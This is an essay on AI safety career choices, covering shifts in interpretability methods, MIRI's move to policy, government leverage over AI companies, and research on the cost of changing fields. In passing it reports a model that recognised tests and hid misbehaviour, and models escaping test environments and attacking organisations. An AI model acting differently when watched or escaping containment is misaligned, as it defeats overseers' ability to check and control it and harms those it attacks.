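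The team wouldn't have changed course because of this result alone, but other groups were finding similar things. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods did about as well on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. Smith and colleagues therefore gave basic research on autoencoders lower priority, and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

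Part of the problem was that researchers had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity using few features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, shows that this measure can be misleading. It tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

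Someone who took up autoencoders when *Towards Monosemanticity* came out would have seen a leading team, at DeepMind, turn away from them about eighteen months later. But the method was still useful. In the DeepMind experiment, autoencoders exposed a fault in the training data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that autoencoders may be poor at acting on concepts people already have in mind but are especially good at finding ones nobody has thought of. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version of the method, more than a year after DeepMind's retreat, so a specialist at DeepMind might have had more need to change employers than to learn a new skill.

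Researchers could also change methods without leaving the field. Subhash Kantamneni, the first author of the critical 2025 paper, was at Anthropic by May 2026 and was a lead author of *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), which presents a method for describing a model's activations in ordinary language. This is only one career, and a successful one, but knowing how the old method failed presumably helped in developing a new one.

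### Back to neurons

Meanwhile, the case against analysing models in terms of neurons was weakening. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computation could be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI and to popularise the evidence for superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence. For example, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained a version of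 the same size on the same data, with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata found something similar in language models. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activations are treated as separate cases. He argues that many neurons that seem to mix concepts are responding to concepts that grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The two percentages aren't directly comparable because both the models and the tools had changed since 2023, and he warns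 that the exact figure depends on what counts as a single job.

A month later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied in another model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, took a different approach by examining what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", which is both the Gospel writer's name and part of the tool's name, John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time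 or less in the cases sampled.

This doesn't yet make neurons the best tool for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Linear probes, which beat autoencoders in 2025, are such classifiers. Skill at building good probes would have been useful under all of these methods.

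### How far researchers disagree

Researchers haven't settled whether the return to neurons is justified. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number overall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number needed for each token (a word or part of one) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 parts would be too long for anyone to read, even if each neuron had a clear function.

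Some researchers still think that neurons mix concepts, including Turner, Wu and Batson in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, August 2026). Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), expects something like superposition in the stream of information that passes between layers, where saving space matters more, but not in the neurons themselves.

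*Media Monitor* also reports two critical responses to Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. This is far below Cammarata's 90 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. A person could know what most parts of a model represent without understanding how they work together.

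Disagreement on this scale makes it hard to say when an agenda has been reversed. It also makes the graduate less likely to find out whether the agenda works during two years on the interpretability team, and finding out is one of the conditions for waiting to be worthwhile.

### From full understanding to practical problems

Studying neurons and using autoencoders are rival ways to reverse-engineer a network. In 2025 and 2026, two of the leading teams also changed their minds about how much effort to put into reverse-engineering networks completely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told Wiblin in September 2025 that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead. That December, his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explained that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific problems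 that might help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. The team also thought it had made serious mistakes in 2024 by trying to improve its autoencoders' scores without checking whether the autoencoders were becoming more useful.

In its main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, so it appeared to have stopped misbehaving altogether in the company's existing tests. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with this awareness. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. Autoencoders did no better than this much simpler technique.

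DeepMind's team thought its members' skills had transferred well to the new problems. It listed experience of altering a model's internals, investigating a strange behaviour in depth and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have a reason to think well of their own training, but the Sonnet example supports the team's view. That problem was practical and had little to do with fully understanding the model, and people who had learned to work with model internals solved part of it.

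Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, and now puts more effort into research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Several of the reasons came from outside the technical argument about neurons. Models had become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which made them harder to monitor by reading what they write, and AI systems had attacked real computer systems, which Anthropic needed to explain. Someone who followed only the research on neurons might have expected Anthropic to become more ambitious about full understanding when its team was spending less time on it.

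### MIRI's move into policy and communication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, made a much larger change. It had spent most of its history on the mathematical theory of alignment, including how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to the institute having become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a long time. MIRI's communications strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut that development down worldwide.

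MIRI had decided that the work was unlikely to be finished soon enough, not that its mathematics was wrong. A theorist could therefore have done excellent research and still seen her employer lose interest in it. The decision depended heavily on timelines, and a specialist in decision theory would have had no special ability to predict it.

The institute's senior staff adapted well. Malo Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive at the time of the change, which suggests that experience of running an organisation remained useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's best-known researchers, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. In a post a year after its publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that it was an instant bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress.

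Their success isn't much of a guide to what would happen to a junior theorist. Yudkowsky had long written for a wide audience, and both men had reputations that a new researcher would lack. One commenter on MIRI's announcement thought the new work "may require quite different skill sets". Late in 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team said on the Effective Altruism Forum that the institute still did some alignment research, though much less than before. MIRI had also set up a Technical Governance Team, which might suit a theorist who was willing to learn about policy. Otherwise she could look for one of the few employers that still wanted experts in agent foundations.

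### Three sizes of change

A new method within an agenda is the smallest of these changes. A new agenda within technical work is larger, and a move out of technical work is larger still.

| Change | Size | What stayed useful |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons to sparse autoencoders, from 2023 | New method | Reading and altering a model's activations |
| Sparse autoencoders to probes and other methods, 2025 | New method | The same skills, and autoencoders for finding unexpected concepts |
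| Features back to neurons, 2026 (disputed) | New method | The same skills, and earlier experience with neurons |
| Full understanding to practical safety problems, 2025–26 | New agenda | Experiments on model internals, investigating odd behaviour |
| Alignment theory to policy and communication at MIRI, 2024 | Move out of technical work | Writing, reputation, running an organisation |

Two years in a policy unit would hardly have prepared the graduate for the changes of method. Broad technical skills, such as programming, statistics and experimental design, would have helped a great deal, but the graduate would learn these on a good interpretability team anyway. A researcher who already knows how to extract and alter a model's activations can probably learn a new way of analysing them in months. If so, frequent changes of method are no reason to turn down the interpretability job.

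The new agendas at DeepMind and Anthropic also called mainly for technical people, but some general skills would have been useful. DeepMind's team might have moved sooner if somebody had asked early in 2024 what a better autoencoder score would let anyone do. A good research manager should ask such questions, which is close to what Bostrom meant by a propensity to use powers better. Clear writing also became more valuable, because Anthropic's team now has to explain publicly why its models misbehaved.

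General skills would have helped most at MIRI. A good writer or an experienced policy adviser could have started on the new work almost immediately, while a theorist might have needed years to become as useful. The graduate's policy job would protect her against a change like this one.

### Why the cases give no reliable rate

These cases can't supply a value for *q*, since each is included because something changed. Researchers had no reason to announce that an agenda had kept its support for years, and other agendas may have lost their last researchers without any announcement, so the selection could make reversals look more or less common than they are. Interpretability is also unusually large and well documented.

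Estimating the reversal rate fairly would mean listing every agenda that existed on some date, following them all for the same number of years and counting how many left their specialists needing to retrain. Arb's surveys of the field could provide the starting list, but somebody would have to ask the researchers which projects they had abandoned.

Even with good data, the frequency of reversals would depend on which changes count. If a new method is enough, interpretability changed direction three times between October 2023 and October 2026, and anyone starting a two-year job in the field during that period could expect at least one change. If only a move out of technical work counts, the evidence here comes from a single organisation. The one-in-three threshold in the ten-year model is based on a specialist needing three years to retrain after a change, so a move like MIRI's should probably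 count towards it, but a new kind of autoencoder shouldn't.

The graduate can get better evidence about her own offer than these cases provide. She could ask the interpretability team what each member worked on in 2024, what they work on now, and how long anyone who changed topics took to become useful again.

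## Whether leverage has moved from AI companies to governments

MIRI's turn to policy involved one small institute. A better-known change affected career advice across the field in August 2024, when 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths and technical safety research from first to second. If governments were gaining power over AI at the companies' expense, people who had trained for technical work might have prepared for the wrong institutions.

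Only part of 80,000 Hours' reasoning was about leverage moving from AI companies to governments. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives nine reasons for its new top career path, and only one mentions that governments had become more willing to act. Another is that governance staff inside AI companies can strongly influence how the technology develops. A third is that experts were increasingly excited about technical governance, which uses technical knowledge to shape policy, for example by working out how to test models for dangerous capabilities. Several others explain why technical work would not be enough. Good policy might win time for safety research, make sure that companies use the results and reduce other dangers, such as deliberate misuse. The path therefore included jobs in companies and jobs for engineers.

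The change was also smaller than it looked. *long term ai policy strategy research and implementation*, an older career review, had already called policy work as important as technical work and more neglected. In 2024 the charity still expected technical research to be the best option for many people. The charity didn't estimate how much better governance work was, but in the ten-year model, a trained specialist who needs three years to retrain should switch only if the new work does over 60 per cent more good per year.

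People who followed the new ranking could also end up with outdated skills. The update listed President Biden's executive order on AI among recent government actions, and drew attention to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill awaiting the governor's signature. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Specialist knowledge of either would have lost much of its value within five months. The European Union's AI Act, which was also on the list, remained in force.

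### Europe's new powers

The clearest legal change is in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

The Commission may soon use these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that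 it is assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the authority to act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers had already contested the Act's reach by October, when Constantin (2026) wrote *'AI must remain under human direction'*. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has strong powers over products but little power over what happens inside a company before release. An expert on the Act would then have little influence over the kind of accident that prompted the inquiry.

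### American power without a new law

The US government's formal powers are a poor guide to what it has done. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

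That same month, the administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

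A White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That statement is hard to reconcile with the June block. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story, also cites an anonymous source who expected companies to need explicit approval for their early-access partners.

The courts have also given the government some support. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models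 was a security risk. But a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling.

The ruling is good evidence that the government has power over AI companies, but weaker evidence for pursuing a career in government. In this case, the Pentagon was resisting limits a company wanted to place on the use of its model. Someone who joins a powerful institution to reduce risk may find that their superiors have other aims.

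Power can also move within a government. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found on 10 September that the framework still hadn't been published. An adviser outside the small group making these decisions might have very little leverage, even if the government as a whole had a great deal.

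### The accord and the three bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. On 3 December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed dates for the commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three for 31 December: to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have had an independent board committee review its compliance.

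The auditors have no binding deadline, and the companies choose and presumably pay them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves". The accord could become stronger, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. It may create useful jobs even if it remains voluntary.

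*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because it would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

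| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would check models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement powers since August | European Commission | Can restrict access |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Company teams and outside auditors | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Can block models that seem too dangerous |
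| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent organisations | Must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

None of the American proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless see real progress, because politicians who had recently spoken only of doing something about AI now have detailed proposals. This gives a graduate reason to think government work may become much more valuable, but she shouldn't judge it as if officials already had the proposed powers.

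### What companies still decide

Companies still choose what to train, and they hold stronger models than those they have released, so they learn about many dangers before any regulator does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and restarted on 1 October. Staff able to investigate the incident or improve the containment could help immediately, but government experts without access to the model could not.

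Companies also help write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. A policy specialist at a company may therefore influence a law before most civil servants see it, although her employer's interests will limit what she can propose.

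Governments have gained leverage, but AI companies still hold much of it. The American government has shown that it can delay a release, the Commission has legal powers it has barely used, and much of governments' other leverage has only been promised. Companies have lost some control over when they release models but kept most of their control over the earlier stages. This is a good reason for the field to have more people in government, but it doesn't imply that technical specialists have become much less useful.

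It is also weak evidence about the graduate's offer. Her department has ministers, so it isn't part of the US government, and it doesn't hold the European Commission's powers. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* predicts that the US federal government will be the most consequential regulator of AI, because it has jurisdiction over the leading companies and important parts of the chip supply chain. Another country's technology unit might influence international negotiations or buy AI systems for public services, but it doesn't have the US government's leverage. She should find out whether any AI company needs her department's permission for anything.

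### Who could work for a regulator or an auditor

How leverage is divided between AI companies and governments matters less to people whose skills are useful in both. Three people illustrate the difference. An evaluator at an AI company designs and runs tests of what models can do. A specialist in the company's safety policies writes the rules on when a model needs more safeguards. A policy generalist in government has worked on several subjects and knows how to turn a proposal into a rule.

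The evaluator has the most portable skill of the three. Under the SAFE AI Act the government would need people to test models, and under the other two bills independent organisations would need them. The accord calls for internal teams and external auditors. All of these arrangements require people to run tests, so she doesn't have to predict which will prevail. 80,000 Hours advises that experience in industry or technical research is often worth more in government than a generic policy background.

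An evaluator who leaves an AI company to do similar work outside it would still have things to learn. Inside a company, she can usually ask the people who trained a model why it behaved strangely. Outside, she may have to negotiate for that access, and she must explain her findings clearly enough that officials can act on them and a company's lawyers can't discredit them. If she works for a regulator, she also needs to know what the law allows the agency to demand. If she owns shares in her former employer, she may have to sell them before anyone trusts her to assess its models.

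The specialist in company policies knows how a company defines an unacceptable risk, who signs off a release and where the wording leaves room for convenient interpretations. This knowledge would be very useful to an auditor checking whether a company has kept its promises. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act would have required risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, which are close to documents the specialist already writes or uses.

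But her knowledge is more vulnerable to changes in the law. Experience of one company's policy helps her judge another's if companies continue to set their own standards, but some of that experience loses its value if the government sets them, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. To work for a regulator, she would need to learn how officials write rules that apply to several companies. For either employer, she would need to understand testing well enough to notice when a result doesn't support a company's claim.

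The policy generalist has the widest choice of causes, but would probably find it hardest to move to an auditor, which mainly checks technical evidence. A regulator would have more use for her. 80,000 Hours thinks implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, and gives the example of American opioid laws. Congress passed major legislation in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because illegally produced fentanyl had become the larger problem. Few evaluators know how to revise a rule as the danger changes and get several agencies to agree to it.

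She would need to learn how AI systems work, what the main tests measure and which technical disputes affect policy. The charity doesn't think she would need to become a leading machine learning researcher, so retraining would be easier than for a move into interpretability. She would still depend on specialists for the hardest judgements.

A general skill can therefore be hard to take from one kind of AI institution to another. The evaluator's skill, by contrast, would lose much of its value if AI stopped being a priority, but she can take it from a company to an auditor or a ministry if leverage moves there. The interpretability job would put the graduate in a fairly similar position, especially if the team uses its methods to test models.

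Nationality and politics restrict these moves, however skilled a person is. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, and some also require a security clearance, which can take many months. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan. When Democrats take control in January 2027, Democratic committee advisers will gain influence and Republican ones will lose it.

### The cost of waiting for certainty

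Someone who waits until governments clearly have the power may arrive too late to help them use it. The companies that agreed to hire auditors by 31 December had four weeks to do so, which is too little time for anyone to learn to audit an AI model. 80,000 Hours warns that policy opportunities can open and close quickly, and that people already in government are better placed to act on them.

Some changes are known further in advance. The AI Act became law in August 2024 and set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Someone who took a two-year policy job when the charity changed its ranking would have finished it just as those powers began, while someone who waited until then to take the job would finish in August 2028. Two years may also be too short to gain much influence. The charity generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into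 AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It prefers fellowships, junior think tank jobs and work that establishes expertise in AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the graduate has ten years in all and needs three to reach a government post where her work matters. She then does 2 units of good a year if governments have gained real power by the end of year two, and none if they haven't. In interpretability, she trains for two years and then does 1 unit a year in either case. Entering government now yields 14 units if power shifts and none if it doesn't. Starting in interpretability, and moving to government after year two only if power has shifted, yields 10 units if it shifts and 8 if it doesn't. At even odds, entering government now averages 7 units and starting in interpretability averages 9, so it is better to wait and see whether power shifts.

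If she had six years in all, moving to government after two would leave her only one useful year there. That year would produce 2 units, while staying in interpretability would produce 4. She would therefore never move, so the option of waiting would be worth nothing. Entering government immediately would be better only if she thought the chance of a shift was above two in three.

The answer changes if technical experience gives her a shorter route into government. If two years of interpretability left her one year away from a useful post, she would reach it as soon as if she had started in government. She would then do as much good there if power shifted, and more good in interpretability if it didn't. A shorter route is plausible for jobs that involve testing models, but much less so for drafting legislation or winning a department's budget, which people learn mostly by working in government.

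## What it costs to change direction

The ten-year model assumed that a specialist whose priority had changed would need three years to become fully useful again. That figure was a guess. We have better evidence about academic researchers and inventors, because their papers and patents show what they worked on before and how others received their later work.

In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the further a paper or patent was from its author's earlier work, the less impact it tended to have. They call this the "pivot penalty". The final version, published in Nature in 2025, covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

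### Measuring a change of direction

Hill and colleagues measured distance by the journals a paper cites. They counted how often a new paper cites each journal, did the same for everything its author had published in the previous three years, and compared the two lists:

pivot = 1 − (*new* · *old*) / (‖*new*‖ × ‖*old*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so that having more references doesn't by itself change a paper's score. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

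Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cite journal A eight times and journal B six times, and her new paper cites B six times and C eight times. Only B appears in both lists, so multiplying the matching entries gives 6 × 6 = 36. Each list, treated as a vector, has a length of 10, so the pivot is 1 − 36/(10 × 10), or 0.64. This is an ordinary amount of movement, close to the 2020 median of 0.60 for papers that weren't about COVID-19. For patents, Hill and colleagues used detailed technology classes instead of journals.

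### The size of the penalty

A paper or patent counted as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year.

| Measure | Closest to earlier work | Furthest from earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a paper is a hit | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| The same chance, compared with the researcher's other papers | 2.1 points higher | 1.8 points lower |
| Chance that a patent is a hit | 8.0% | 3.8% |

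About three quarters of the gap remains when each researcher's papers are compared only with her other papers, so the gap doesn't arise simply because less able people move more. Taking the 5 per cent average as the baseline, a researcher's chance of a hit falls from roughly 7 per cent for work close to her old subject to 3 per cent for work far from it.

The penalty appeared in 93 per cent of the 154 fields studied, and it has grown over five decades. Hill and colleagues found little sign that outsiders make up for frequent failures with occasional breakthroughs that insiders would have missed. Papers far from their authors' earlier work were even rarer among the top 0.1 per cent than among the top 5 per cent.

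The penalty may arise partly because readers don't know the newcomer. It was about 28 per cent smaller when the same researcher published several papers in one journal, which suggests that reputation explains only part of it. Papers far from an author's earlier work also combined existing research in more unusual ways, but drew less on the combinations that specialists in the subject normally use. Newcomers apparently had new ideas but didn't know the field well enough to make the most of them.

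The penalty was slightly larger for senior researchers, but it was substantial even for people just starting their careers. Large teams and teams with new co-authors tended to produce papers with more impact, but the penalty remained in both. If the graduate moved to a new subject, she would probably do better on a good team than alone, but Hill and colleagues' results give her no reason to expect the team to remove the penalty.

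### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 was close to a controlled test of a sudden change in priorities. Nobody had worked on the disease before it appeared, and by May 2020 it was the subject of 4.5 per cent of all new scientific papers. The people who wrote those papers had moved a long way from their earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82.

The COVID-19 papers were too new to judge well by citations, so Hill and colleagues looked at how often each journal's past papers had been hits. By this measure COVID-19 papers did much better than others, as one would expect when journal editors were keen to publish them. But the penalty for moving far from earlier work was just as clear, and it cancelled most of the benefit. The 45 per cent of COVID-19 papers furthest from their authors' earlier work appeared, on average, in less successful journals than papers on other subjects by people who had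 moved no more than usual.

Those researchers may still have been right to move. An ecologist who wrote a modest paper on how the virus spread through hospital wards may have done more good than she would have with a celebrated paper on beetles. If moving halves what she achieves but the new problem is three times as important, she does 50% more good by moving. The pandemic evidence concerns only how much less successful her work is likely to be.

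It also supports having specialists ready in many fields. Hill and colleagues argued that the world would have coped worse with the pandemic without people who already had relevant training, and they recommended investing in a diverse set of scientists to manage risk. They thought organisations entering a new area might do better to hire experts in it than to move their existing staff. A safety team that followed this advice could adapt well to a new priority, but its existing specialists could have to look for work.

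### Limits of the evidence

Citations are a poor measure of social value, especially in AI safety, where a confidential test that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model might never produce a paper. Hill and colleagues also checked some outcomes outside academia. Inventors were 43 per cent less likely to cite papers in patents when the work was furthest from the researchers' earlier subjects than when it was closest. Patents furthest from the inventors' earlier subjects added 29 per cent less to the market value of the companies that owned them than the closest patents did. These results make it harder to dismiss the penalty as academic snobbery, though market value doesn't measure reductions in catastrophic risk.

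People who move may also differ from those who stay. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) found that mid-career scientists were the most likely to move into AI research, and that people were less likely to move in years when they published a lot or after a long time in their current field. Some probably moved because their work was going badly. Comparing the same researcher across different years doesn't solve this problem, since her work may have been going badly in the year she moved and well in the years she didn't.

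Hill and colleagues therefore looked for people who had an outside reason to move. Using 13,456 retracted papers, they compared 146,744 researchers who had cited one before its retraction with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After a retraction, the first group moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group, by 2.5 percentage points, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.4 points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper several times, the figures were 3.7 and 0.7 points. This is decent evidence that moving causes some of the penalty. But a retraction could also cast doubt on research that relied on the retracted paper, and that research would have suffered even if its author had not changed direction.

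The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained one evaluation of the study, which Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The evaluator praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that people who move might be rewarded later, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that the measure would have been better based on fields than journals. Hill and colleagues had already answered some of these points by showing similar results when they used broader fields or counted citations over other periods. The complaint about neglected benefits is harder to answer with citation data.

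The measure can also give a generalist a high pivot score for a paper on a subject she has worked on before. If a researcher has divided her earlier references equally among *k* journals and her new paper cites only one of those journals, her pivot is 1 − 1/√*k*, which is 0.5 for four journals and 0.68 for ten. Some of the pivot penalty may therefore come from having broad interests rather than from leaving a specialism.

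Finally, the main measure compares a paper only with the researcher's work from the previous three years. A chemist who moves into biology and stays there will, after a few years, be publishing papers close to her recent work. The penalty therefore applies to work done soon after a move and gives little evidence about whether people catch up, which Hill and colleagues listed as a question for future research. They also couldn't count the months people spend learning before they have anything to publish.

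### What happens to people who keep switching

Changing direction looks better in longer-term studies. *Become a better you* (2021) compared the citations of scientists' early and late papers and found that the further scientists had moved in between, the more likely their later work was to have greater impact. Some may have moved into "hot" fields where papers get more citations, but the study found a strong correlation in all the cases it examined. Both results could be true if the first papers after a move are weak and later ones are better. The comparison also leaves out anyone who moved, struggled and stopped publishing.

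Some research measures disruption instead of popularity. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on, because it has largely replaced that work. A disruptive paper in a small field can still have few readers, so people who explore could be more disruptive without getting more citations. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) examined 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years. At every stage of their careers, the quarter who explored the most fields were more likely to produce highly disruptive papers than the quarter who explored the fewest. They also published substantially fewer papers each year. The sample excludes scientists with shorter careers, which probably makes exploring look safer than it is.

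The timing of a switch seems to matter. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that scientists who often changed topic in their first twelve years tended to publish less overall, while those who often changed topic after that tended to publish more. Frequent switchers got fewer citations per paper at every stage. This is roughly the opposite of the usual advice to build transferable skills first and specialise later. But the scientists were moving between research topics, which isn't the same as learning to manage people or write clearly. Established scientists may also have more money and better students, so their success might be what lets them switch topics.

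How far researchers move when they change topic matters as well as how often they do it. In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) measured both, using more than 31 million papers in physics, biomedicine and chemistry. The researchers who did best changed topic often but stayed within closely related areas, and their later papers received up to 19 per cent more citations than other people's. For the graduate, that pattern is much more like moving between interpretability, model testing and control than alternating between research and the civil service.

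### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Everyone in these studies either moved to a new subject or stayed with an old one. A specialist's subject may also change while she stays in it. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili studied a case where this happened suddenly and for reasons unrelated to the specialists' own work.

That independence is hard to find, because talented specialists may be the reason a field moves fast, and a researcher then can't tell whether they benefited from its speed or caused it. The Soviet collapse, which Teodoridis and colleagues date from 1989, brought new results to mathematicians elsewhere and unexpectedly sped up some fields of theoretical mathematics more than others. The team could therefore compare specialists with generalists, before and after the collapse, in fields that had sped up a lot and in fields that hadn't.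 Specialists had experience in one narrow area of knowledge, while generalists had spread a similar amount over several.

Generalists did better where the pace of change was slower, and specialists did better where it increased. Teodoridis and colleagues explain this by treating new ideas as combinations of old ones. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the good combinations of what they know, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere and have time to keep up. In a fast field, new results keep arriving and specialists are the first to see how to use them, while generalists have to follow several literatures at once and fall behind in the one that matters. Other mathematicians apparently noticed the difference, because they sought out specialists more as collaborators when the pace was faster, and generalists more when it was slower.

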